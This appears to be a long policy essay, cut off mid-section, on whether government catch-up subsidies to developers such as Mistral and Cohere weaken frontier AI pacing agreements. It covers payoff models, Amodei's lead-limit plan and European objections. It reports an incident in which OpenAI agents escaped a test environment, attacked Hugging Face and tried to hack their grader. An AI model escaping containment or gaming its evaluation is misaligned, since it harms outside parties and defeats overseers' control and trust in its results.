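# Does subsidising mid-tier AI developers make coordination on frontier safety harder?

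## Catch-up subsidies, the frontier and safety agreements

A handful of companies, most of them American, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many governments don't want to depend on these companies, so they pay domestic developers to catch up. Meanwhile, the leading companies and some governments are trying to agree on safety standards and a slower pace of development. Both efforts accelerated in autumn 2026. In September, the leaders of the four biggest US laboratories endorsed slowing down (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In late October, Canada committed up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere, a Toronto developer, to help it build "far more advanced models" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*). The question is whether such spending makes a safety agreement harder to reach or keep.

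Some of the urgency comes from an episode in June 2026. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign access. Washington later lifted the restriction, but Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, treat the affair as a reminder that much of the world gets frontier AI at American discretion. The response, usually called sovereign AI, is a state's effort to have AI models or computing power under its own control.

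### What counts as a catch-up subsidy

A catch-up subsidy is public money, equity, computing power or a guaranteed purchase meant to bring a trailing developer closer to the best models. The simplest form is a grant. South Korea's science ministry gives grants to a consortium under SK Telecom, which trained a 519-billion-parameter model from scratch on chips it obtained itself, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A government can also supply the computing power. France spent about $44 million on some 1,500 new AI chips for Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer, as part of a plan to give French researchers and start-ups domestic capacity. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, describes that upgrade and state backing for the 2023 venture rounds in which Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany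 sold shares.

Under a procurement contract, a ministry promises to buy the developer's services for some years, which gives the developer revenue it can plan around or borrow against. Under a loan guarantee, the state promises to repay the lender if the developer cannot. The lender then accepts a lower interest rate, and the treasury pays nothing unless the developer defaults.

Government equity bought on commercial terms is a borderline case. Economists usually define a subsidy as the part of the support that the recipient could not have got on the market, so a government that buys the same shares at the same price as private investors is not subsidising the company. Similarly, under the World Trade Organization's agreement on subsidies, state equity confers a benefit only if the investment departs from the usual practice of private investors. The Canadian government calls its Cohere stake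 "a commercial investment" and announced it alongside private backers, but it attached commitments on jobs and a Canadian headquarters, which serve a government's purposes more than a shareholder's.

For safety coordination, though, the discount on the shares matters less than additionality, which is how much of the result would not have happened without the state. A fairly priced stake doesn't change the race if private investors would have bought it anyway, but it can move a developer forward just as a grant can if nobody else would have bought it.

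Most sovereign AI spending is not catch-up spending. Of the 185 government-backed projects that CNAS had counted by June 2026, 59 percent were for infrastructure such as data centres, 32 percent for models and 9 percent for data. Most countries with model projects take an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and train it further on local data. Only 21 projects were training models from scratch, all below the frontier, though that was more than double the number at the end of 2024. Chatham House, a London think tank, reviewed national strategies and found that countries' motives include security, growth, better public services and the protection of languages and values. It judged that only the United States and China seek to dominate the most advanced AI. A model built for Indonesia's local languages is therefore a poor example of catch-up spending, whatever its budget.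 Computing centres are harder to classify, because a cluster bought for hospitals and universities can later be used to train larger models.

### Near the frontier, by which measure

The frontier is the capability level of the best AI models at a given time. A mid-tier developer is a company or public project that trains its own general-purpose models but trails the frontier by months or more. How far a developer trails depends on what one measures.

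People most often measure a developer's distance from the frontier in time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that US frontier companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six months to a year. Taken literally, the definition above makes the best Chinese developers mid-tier, though few people use the term that way. When progress speeds up, a six-month lead can also reflect a larger difference in ability than a full-year lead did before.

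Test scores give another answer, which varies by test. Singapore's government funded a family of models called SEA-LION. The first version had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, while GPT-4, then OpenAI's best public model, had roughly 1.8 trillion. Chavez reports that GPT-4 was significantly better overall, but that SEA-LION was better at judging the emotional tone of text in Southeast Asian languages. Indices of national capacity diverge further. The Global AI Index for 2024, which Chatham House reproduces, scored 83 countries on investment, innovation and implementation, and placed Singapore third, ahead of Britain and France. That ranking reflects how well prepared the state is and has little to do with how good its models are.

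Distance from the frontier can also be measured by inputs. According to CNAS, 90 percent of the computing power needed for frontier AI is in the United States and China, so nearly everyone else looks far behind. Buyers may care more about what Winter-Levy and colleagues call the "frontier premium", which is how much better the top systems are than models that cost little or nothing to use. A developer's own description is weak evidence of its position. Chatham House notes that Mistral mocks the "religious" obsession with human-level AI but still promotes itself as a frontier company.

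Relative and absolute capability also matter differently for safety. A developer one year behind doesn't threaten the leader's position, but its models can do roughly what the best models could do a year earlier. If those earlier models could help with a cyberattack, so can this developer's. Relative capability matters most for an agreement about the speed of development, while absolute capability matters most for a rule about safeguards against misuse.

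### Three kinds of safety coordination

Safety coordination means any arrangement in which developers or states accept limits or duties on the understanding that others do too. Used loosely, the term also covers norm adoption, in which a developer adopts a safety practice without a binding agreement. The number of developers may have quite different effects on pacing agreements, shared standards and the spread of norms.

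Under a pacing agreement, the parties deliberately slow the improvement of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that this does not mean halting training; companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Some pacing agreements are more difficult than others. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) gives Amodei's ranking for deals between states: a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible, joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors would be harder still. Developers outside the agreement do the most damage to this kind of agreement, because they can gain ground during every month of restraint. Amodei therefore argues that democracies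 can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese ones.

A shared standard with outside checks regulates how laboratories develop AI without limiting how fast they do it. One example is Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, in which an independent team with offices, badges and company laptops checks whether a laboratory keeps to its safety commitments. Another is the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Such a standard keeps much of its value when a laboratory stays out, because the signatories' models are still tested and the outsider only avoids the cost and delay of compliance. That advantage is small where testing is cheap, but where testing holds up a release by months, the standard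 starts to work like a pacing agreement.

Safety norms can spread between developers without a formal agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that "almost without fail" those companies become more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible and could work without a minimum number of participants, as long as developers compete for the same researchers, customers or press. He adds that the effect is stronger when the leading company sets the example. A newcomer hiring in the same market might feel as much pressure as any other developer, while one with a guaranteed government customer might feel less.

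### Free riding and the prisoner's dilemma

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They said nobody starts one because each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Economists call the underlying problem free riding. One developer's restraint lowers the danger for everyone, including developers that don't hold back, so each would prefer to leave the restraint to the others.

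The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to pace or to race. A's payoff comes first in each cell below, and higher numbers are better.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing or 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing or 1 by pacing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced.

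Repetition can rescue the agreement. Let A and B choose again every period, and let each answer a single breach by racing for ever after. Keeping the agreement then yields 3 in every period, while breaking it yields 4 once and 2 from then on. Write δ, a number between 0 and 1, for the weight a party gives to the next period relative to the present one. Keeping the agreement pays if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ),

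which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. This threshold is the critical discount factor: the least weight that parties must give to future gains for an agreement to be worth keeping. The calculation assumes that each side can see a breach, and for that reason Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable. It also assumes a long future. A developer that expects to win outright within a year has little reason to fear retaliation in later rounds.

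The payoffs are open to dispute. If a developer racing alone risks a disaster that would hurt it too, its payoff might be 2.5 instead of 4. Each developer would then do best to pace if the other paces and race if the other races, so mistrust would be a bigger obstacle than the temptation to race alone. Amodei leans toward this view when he writes that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

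The payoffs change if there is a third developer, C, that has signed nothing. While A and B hold back, C catches up, and the value of joint pacing to A and B falls below 3. If it falls below 2, they do better by racing each other than by pacing together, and the agreement fails even if they trust each other completely. The fear is that government subsidies are creating a developer like C.

### From subsidy to safety in four links

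Spelled out, the fear depends on a chain of four claims:

1. The subsidy moves a developer forward.
2. That developer becomes a party whose conduct matters to the others.
3. More parties, or closer ones, make agreement harder.
4. A weaker agreement means less safety.

Any of the four claims could be false even if the others are true. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all four are true would be about 24 percent.

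It is disputed whether subsidies move developers closer to the frontier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) assumes that no middle power can match US or Chinese capabilities alone. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) suggests that defence spending and the drive for technological sovereignty may soon challenge the assumption that other countries cannot catch up. Public money may also replace private money that would have come anyway, or pay for equipment without producing a competitive model.

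A developer can advance without affecting a pacing agreement, because the nearest developer outside the agreement limits how far its members will slow down. If Chinese laboratories 6–12 months behind already cap how far American ones will slow down, a subsidised laboratory 18 months behind does not tighten the cap. It would begin to matter if Washington and Beijing reached a deal, since the next developer in line would then be the nearest outsider. It could also matter in a long slowdown. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. In that time, even a distant follower could reach the frontier. A developer can also have political effects before its models are capable enough to affect pacing. Chavez points out that a country with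 its own model may gain a seat in AI governance negotiations that it would otherwise lack.

The claim about more or closer parties combines the number of developers with the gap between them, and a subsidy can change each separately. Funding an existing developer narrows the gap without adding a competitor, whereas a new national laboratory adds a competitor that may remain far behind. Either could sign a safety agreement, and the government funding it could insist that it does.

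As for the last link, little safety is lost when an agreement that demands little fails. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Legislation could also impose testing whether or not the companies agree among themselves. Some critics would even say that an agreement can reduce safety. Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, spent the Saturday of the September announcements promoting the argument that a slowdown merely lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up. If that is right, a strict agreement among careful developers could leave the world less safe than a loose one, at least while careless developers stay outside it.

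## The case that subsidies make coordination harder

Subsidies could weaken a safety agreement by helping outsiders get closer to the leading laboratories, which would then have less time to hold back. This argument comes from Amodei's essay of September 2026, but he applied it to Chinese projects, and extending it to subsidised companies in allied countries takes a further argument. Subsidies could also bring in companies and governments that won't sign the agreement, or that sign and then cheat.

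### Amodei's plan

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. First, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about that summer, and he feared that it would advance faster than people could learn to understand and control the results. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, attacked outside companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He also thinks an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

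His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, who can examine its training processes as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with support from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

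Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the summary in *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the evaluators may publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Anthropic may redact passages only for security, legal, commercial or third-party confidentiality, and the evaluators may say publicly when a redaction mattered. Amodei cites the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent.

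For coordination among democracies, he wants regulation to cover every US frontier laboratory, so that none loses ground to competitors by slowing down. In the meantime, companies would set voluntary standards, which would require an antitrust waiver because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. He prefers capability checkpoints to limits on computing power because he thinks companies could game the limits more easily. For example, a model able to break out of common sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test AI, would need certified alignment properties before release.

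Amodei is least sure about reaching agreement with China. He would model his speed limit on AI that builds AI on the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, and he thinks a full pause is unlikely any time soon. He would therefore keep the American lead as large as possible by denying China advanced chips and cracking down on smuggling, theft of models and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

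In the November 2026 sequel, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Such rules would bind a developer in Paris or Toronto only if its own government passed similar ones or Washington made compliance a condition of selling in the United States.

### How far the leaders can slow down

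Amodei's lead limit, which caps a slowdown at the lead over Chinese projects, is a claim about arithmetic. Beyond that point, in the words that Berkowitz quotes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.)

Suppose the nearest outsider is a Chinese laboratory 8 months behind, and a European developer 14 months behind also refuses to sign. The leaders can then give up at most 8 months of their lead. Europe now subsidises its developer.

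| | Chinese laboratory | European developer | Most the leaders can give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 8 months behind | 14 months behind | 8 months |
| Small subsidy | 8 months behind | 10 months behind | 8 months |
| Large subsidy | 8 months behind | 5 months behind | 5 months |
| Large subsidy, Europe signs | 8 months behind | Bound by the agreement | 8 months |
| No subsidy, China signs | Bound by the agreement | 14 months behind | 14 months |
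| Small subsidy, China signs | Bound by the agreement | 10 months behind | 10 months |

A subsidy shortens the limit only if the recipient stays outside the agreement and becomes the outsider closest to the leaders. The small subsidy has no effect on the limit today, but it shortens it by 4 months once China has signed. Subsidies therefore matter most after China signs, which is the outcome that advocates of pacing are working towards.

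Leaders with an 8-month lead can slow down for more than 8 months. At half their normal speed, they lose half a month of lead each calendar month, so an 8-month lead lasts 16 months and a 5-month lead lasts 10. The extra time for safety work still equals the lead they give up. American leads over China are seldom longer than six months to a year, so this extra time barely reaches the bottom of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. Losing 3 more months to a subsidised outsider would remove a significant share of it.

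The arithmetic assumes, perhaps wrongly, that outsiders keep their speed whatever the leaders do. *America First*, a Substack essay, suggests, explicitly as speculation, that tools for pacing American laboratories would also slow open models elsewhere, and so might preserve the American lead. Suppose that half of an outsider's progress comes from copying the leaders. When the leaders drop to half speed, the outsider drops to three quarters, and the 8-month lead lasts 32 months instead of 16. The leaders could then give up 16 months of progress before the outsider caught up. If so, a subsidy that paid a follower to do its own research could do harm even without narrowing the gap, because it would make the follower less reliant on copying.

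The size of the lead also depends on what is measured. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the leader is ahead in, by how much and for how long, and notes that one country may have the better model while another uses more AI in its factories. A subsidised developer might be 5 months behind in writing software and 14 months behind in cyberattack. Which gap sets the limit depends on what the leaders fear would happen if they were overtaken.

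Getting to within 5 months would also cost far more than most governments are spending. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht concludes from middle powers' years of failure that they are not set up to compete at the frontier, but he wants them to try together. In his introduction to a podcast with Leicht, Reed gives an estimate of about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies. Canada's C$1.6 billion for Cohere is well under one percent of that.

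### From Chinese rivals to allied ones

Amodei gives two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead, in a passage that Bauschard quotes. Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that US companies are trying to prevent, and even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily. The military reason hardly applies to a company in France or Canada. The alignment reason could apply anywhere, since a model that escapes control is just as dangerous wherever it was trained. But it supports extending the limit to a subsidised company only if that company is less careful than the leaders, and anyone who proposes the extension must show this. They can't simply assume that the leaders are more careful, because the agents in the July incident belonged to OpenAI.

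Another argument is that an allied competitor makes restraint more expensive. If an American laboratory holds back a model for five months while Mistral sells one as good, the American company loses customers. It can choose to accept that loss, and Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. But he regards a Chinese lead as a danger that no company should accept. An allied subsidy could add to that danger if the developer published its model's parameters, because Chinese laboratories could build on them and narrow the gap with American ones.

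Amodei proposes that developers in all democratic countries coordinate, so allied companies would be outside the agreement only if they refused to join. The rest of the case against subsidies explains why they would refuse, or would sign and not comply.

### Five premises about the agreement itself

1. An agreement needs the consent of every developer near the frontier, and subsidies put more developers there.
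2. A follower has less to lose than a leader if it cheats and the agreement collapses.
3. With more laboratories in more countries, cheating is harder to see.
4. A company that takes public money to catch up has a mandate against slowing down.
5. A state that has invested in a company will defend it against limits.

If all five hold, subsidies make an agreement harder to reach and harder to keep.

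Events in September 2026 support the claim about consent. Six days after the heads of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026) reported in *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* that companies further back had responded quite differently. Mistral accused "some incumbents" of using the moment to consolidate their position and seeking regulation that would favour them. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called the leaders' plan "a cartel by any other name". Without subsidies, rising costs might reduce the number of companies at the frontier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states that only four or five technology giants, with their computing partners, could operate there in 2024, and predicts that cost trends alone will concentrate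 frontier training further if they continue. Subsidies work against this concentration, which would otherwise make agreement easier.

But the leaders may not need everyone's consent. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls it untenable to think that middle powers can exert much influence on frontier development in the United States and China. If so, their refusal would not obstruct much, at least until one of their developers became the outsider closest to the frontier. Governments could also pool their money. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes joint development by "bridge powers", countries other than the two leaders, and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from such countries or work in them. A joint project would add fewer parties than separate national programmes.

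The earlier prisoner's dilemma can illustrate the claim about cheating. Each developer gets 3 if both pace, 2 if both race and 4 if it races alone. The critical discount factor is the gain from a breach divided by the difference between the breach payoff and the racing payoff, or (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2. These payoffs treat the developers as equals, but joint pacing may leave a follower in second place and so be worth less to it. If joint pacing is worth only 2.2, the threshold rises to (4 − 2.2)/(4 − 2) = 0.9, and the follower will keep the agreement only if it cares about the future almost as much as the present. Cartel theory suggests that adding members can also raise the threshold.

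The weak point is the assumed payoff of 4 for cheating. A developer far behind can't win the race by cheating for a few months, so its payoff may be nearer 2.5, which lowers the threshold to (2.5 − 2.2)/(2.5 − 2) = 0.6. A follower close enough to take the lead is more tempted to cheat, and a large subsidy could bring a developer that close. Cheating also exposes a developer to harm from its own accidents. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI did so to protect itself, without an agreement requiring it.

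Cheating gets harder to detect as laboratories multiply, because each needs its own team of evaluators and each new country has to let them in. A government that funds a model to avoid depending on foreigners may be reluctant to give foreign inspectors the same access as staff, especially if the developer also works for its defence ministry, as Cohere does in some countries. Yet cheating is hard to detect even among the present leaders. *Pacing the Frontier*, by laboratory employees, says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately. Subsidies can also make detection easier, since a ministry that pays for a computing cluster can demand to know what runs on it. Some opponents of pacing also support inspection. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote that it was time to accelerate but still endorsed embedded evaluators.

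Companies that are behind say openly that catching up is their priority. Constantin (2026) reported in *'A cover for the negligence'* that Mistral has no plans to slow down and that its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, expects its next generation of models to close the gap with American laboratories "very significantly". Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, told Loeve and colleagues that the pacing debate was irrelevant to European firms, which first had to catch up.

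Whether subsidies cause this attitude is much less clear. Gomez published his attack on 13 September, about six weeks before Canada announced its investment in Cohere, so the investment can't explain it unless the company was already counting on the money. Any company whose business depends on catching up has reason to dislike a slowdown, and private investors can be as impatient as ministers. A subsidy may make plans harder to change, however. A privately funded company can change its plans after a frightening incident, while one with a public contract for "far more advanced models" may have to renegotiate first. Even then, a mandate to reach today's frontier is compatible with a limit on what anyone builds beyond it. Amodei's checkpoints, for example, would not delay a follower whose models can't yet defeat a sandbox.

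Governments have already taken their companies' side. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, told Reuters he could see the leading developers' self-interest in "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place". Germany's digital ministry called stopping AI development unrealistic given Europe's need for digital sovereignty. Once a state owns shares, limiting the company also reduces the value of a public asset, and the minister who approved the purchase has to explain the loss.

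The same governments might resist even if they owned nothing, because they fear dependence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that Washington can now revoke it. Abolishing subsidies would not remove that fear. Still, the premise about state ownership is harder to dismiss than the one about company mandates. Regulation reaches a French or Canadian developer mainly through its own government, so a state with a stake in the company can keep it outside an agreement even if its managers would sign.

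### Who makes the argument, and what they stand to gain

The lead limit comes from Amodei, and it suits his company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The limit permits restraint only up to the size of the lead, so it never requires Anthropic to fall behind a Chinese rival, and the accompanying export controls hold those rivals back. Anthropic made the same case in a paper with two scenarios for 2028, which urges democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already come to present AI as a matter of national security, and how Anthropic's leadership argued that an American pause would only hand power to others.

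Some people with less at stake accept parts of the case. Karpf, a critic of Amodei, agrees that a commercial race between unregulated companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He is more sceptical of Anthropic's strategy, because a company that races to set a good example also induces others to race. That objection applies to both leading developers and subsidised followers.

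Mistral and Cohere provide the best evidence that followers will refuse to coordinate, although both deny that their catching up is a problem. They also have interests of their own. Mistral's Mensch called the American lead "not extremely large" in an interview in which he also described raising capital for bigger models, and a company raising capital has a strong reason to say so. Cohere's Gomez says that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them. He cites the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, as a warning. In 1975 it gave three credit-rating firms official status, and it never published criteria for others to earn it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give subprime mortgage securities their top rating. If the comparison holds, keeping newcomers out would make a safety agreement easier to reach but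 its inspectors less reliable.

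## The case that subsidies do no harm or help

People who think subsidies are harmless or helpful give four reasons. Some think the recipients are too far behind for a safety agreement to need them. Others think that an agreement without them would be a cartel, that a government needs a capable developer in order to bargain for safety, or that a newcomer might be more careful than today's leaders. The first and third reasons conflict, because a company too weak to disturb an agreement would give its government little leverage over it.

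### Too far behind to matter

Only the leaders push AI to new levels of capability, so perhaps only they have to slow down. Dario Amodei said in August 2026 that he would prefer this kind of arrangement, during an argument with the investor Gavin Baker that Kahn (2026) describes in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* Baker had said on a podcast that Anthropic wanted only itself and the US government to decide who could use very powerful AI. David Sacks, the podcast's co-host, accused the company of "regulatory capture", by which he meant using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet.

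Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Amodei wrote that in Anthropic's preferred version of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by laboratory employees, the limits would apply only to the most advanced models and followers would be free to catch up. He added that this would hurt the frontier laboratories' business and help their challengers. The exemption is his own reading of *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks for tools to pace "frontier-wide progress" and does not mention followers.

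If governments adopted Amodei's version, a subsidy to a developer 14 months behind would not harm the agreement at first. Mistral and Cohere could carry on as planned, and they would gain on the leaders. However, Amodei wrote in the September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which seems to conflict with his August remark that it would hurt their business. Both statements can be true if the leaders keep their positions relative to one another and the followers stay too far back to take many customers, but a successful subsidy would bring the followers close enough to take them.

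The best reply to the irrelevance argument is that followers don't always stay behind. In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model called Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A slowdown would also make catching up easier. Suppose an agreement slows the leaders to half their normal speed and covers any developer within 3 months of them. A follower that starts 14 months behind and keeps its normal speed gains half a month every month, so the agreement covers it after 22 months. If a subsidy has already cut its lag to 8 months, the agreement covers it after 10 months.

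Someone then has to tell this developer to slow down, just as its government's subsidy is about to pay off. Amodei supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier. Quartz (2026) reports that he wants mandatory pre-release tests for all sufficiently capable models, wherever they come from, with exemptions for less capable ones from start-ups and universities. The exemption therefore postpones the dispute about subsidised developers without settling it. The delay may still be very valuable if the leaders use the extra time for safety work.

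How regulators define a follower also matters. If they exempt every model that is a year behind the best one, the exempt models keep getting more dangerous as the frontier moves, and nobody has to test them. If they exempt models below a fixed level of capability, followers will eventually reach that level even if the leaders stop. Amodei's examples include both kinds of rule and the financial threshold in SB 53, which does not measure capability.

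Amodei isn't lenient toward every follower, either. Anthropic doesn't want China to catch up, and the crackdown on distillation that he proposes to prevent this could also slow a European developer that trained its models on the outputs of American models.

For now, the irrelevance argument describes Europe fairly well. Nolan (2026), in *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, describes Mistral as still chasing the frontier and relying on American technology to do so. But Mistral rejects that description, and the governments paying companies to catch up presumably do too, since they would be wasting their money if it stayed true.

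### A pact among incumbents

In June 2026, well before Amodei published his plan, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, accused the American laboratories of "marketing of fear" and said that the regulation they wanted would entrench monopolies, as franceinfo reported in *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026).

Mistral's September statement was more measured than the one line most English-language reports quoted. According to AFP's *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores* (2026), Mistral acknowledged that AI models become powerful actors when people give them tools and some freedom to act. It said that careless deployment of AI agents had already had serious consequences, and that safe deployment requires suitable computing infrastructure, proper oversight and strict separation of access rights. It also accused some companies of promoting rules to favour themselves. Mensch was blunter on X the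 day before, telling companies that there would be no apocalypse for them if they didn't slow down in building their own models and systems.

On 29 September Mensch told CNBC that the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", as Constantin reported. If the July attack on Hugging Face happened because OpenAI failed to contain its agents, the remedy is better containment at OpenAI, and a developer in Paris has no reason to slow down. Amodei, however, thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Mensch has a commercial interest in blaming his competitors' negligence, because Mistral competes with them and supplies businesses with systems for monitoring agents.

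Loeve and colleagues gathered most of the other European reactions, nearly all of them hostile to a slowdown.

| Speaker | Position in September 2026 | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Roland Lescure, French finance minister | Suspects the leaders of wanting to stay first | The French state has backed Mistral |
| Germany's digital ministry | Considers it unrealistic to stop AI development | Wants digital sovereignty for Europe |
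| Kristian Kersting, AI professor in Darmstadt | Calls the plan "regulatory capture" | No obvious commercial stake |
| Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face | Wants to accelerate, but supports embedded evaluators | Hosts other developers' models; OpenAI's agents attacked his company |
| Daniel Abbou, head of Germany's AI industry association | Thinks the debate is beside the point until European firms catch up | Represents those firms |
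| Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of Proton, a Swiss privacy software company | Calls the American position "totally self-serving" | Sells alternatives to American services |
| Ben Brooks, policy head at Black Forest Labs, a German AI developer | Fears that "arbitrary thresholds" will chill open innovation near the frontier | His company could cross such thresholds |

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was less hostile. She said the EU's AI rules put it in a position to shape global efforts to address the risks.

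Kersting's criticism is the most useful because it shows what would have to change. He objects to a handful of large companies deciding for themselves what counts as dangerous, choosing the inspectors and asking for an exemption from competition law. A legislature could define the danger instead, and a public body could appoint the inspectors. The exemption is harder to avoid, because a joint speed limit is an agreement between competitors to restrict what they do. Even if they agree to it for safety, they also spare each other the cost of racing.

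Some Americans with no European company to protect make similar complaints. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes another way to structure the safety talks. Karpf attacks Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic's evaluators would be there by invitation. He argues that if they earned a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, they would end up applying for jobs at Anthropic.

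The cartel charge leads to the practical objection that states may not follow rules they had no part in writing. France, for example, would probably have to help enforce any agreement on Mistral, and its finance minister already suspects the purpose is to hold back other countries' companies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* extends the objection to Amodei's larger plan, arguing that if frontier AI is as dangerous as he believes, a coalition of democracies is too narrow to govern it. The institute wants a United Nations process on verification, in which the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting.

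Supporters of a pact can answer much of this. Amodei's preferred version would let competitors catch up, whereas a cartel normally tries to keep them out. The leaders have also made sacrifices that are hard to explain as publicity. OpenAI postponed its share sale over safety concerns, according to AFP, and cancelled the release of a model the day before Mensch spoke to CNBC. Karpf notes, however, that Anthropic did not delay its own share sale. A letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) asked the laboratories for a pacing framework that outsiders could verify, as a stopgap that would not replace legislation. On rules and competition more generally, Kahn notes that food safety rules probably favour large restaurant chains and somewhat reduce the number of restaurants, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 of them.

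Even if the cartel charge is entirely right, it is about who writes the rules and gives little support to subsidies. A government can help draft a treaty without owning a stake in an AI company. If France and Canada paid to bring Mistral and Cohere into the pact, it would gain two members but look no more legitimate to people in Kenya. Delangue rejects the slowdown but not the inspectors, which suggests that some opponents could accept part of a deal now. Mistral's own list of what safe deployment requires could be the start of a shared standard.

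### Leverage for governments

One argument is that subsidising a domestic developer gives a country bargaining power. A country that rents its AI from American companies risks losing access if it offends the US government, and it has little to withhold in return. With a capable developer of its own, it could refuse terms it disliked, offer restraint in exchange for restraint by others, and press for stricter safety rules without fearing retaliation.

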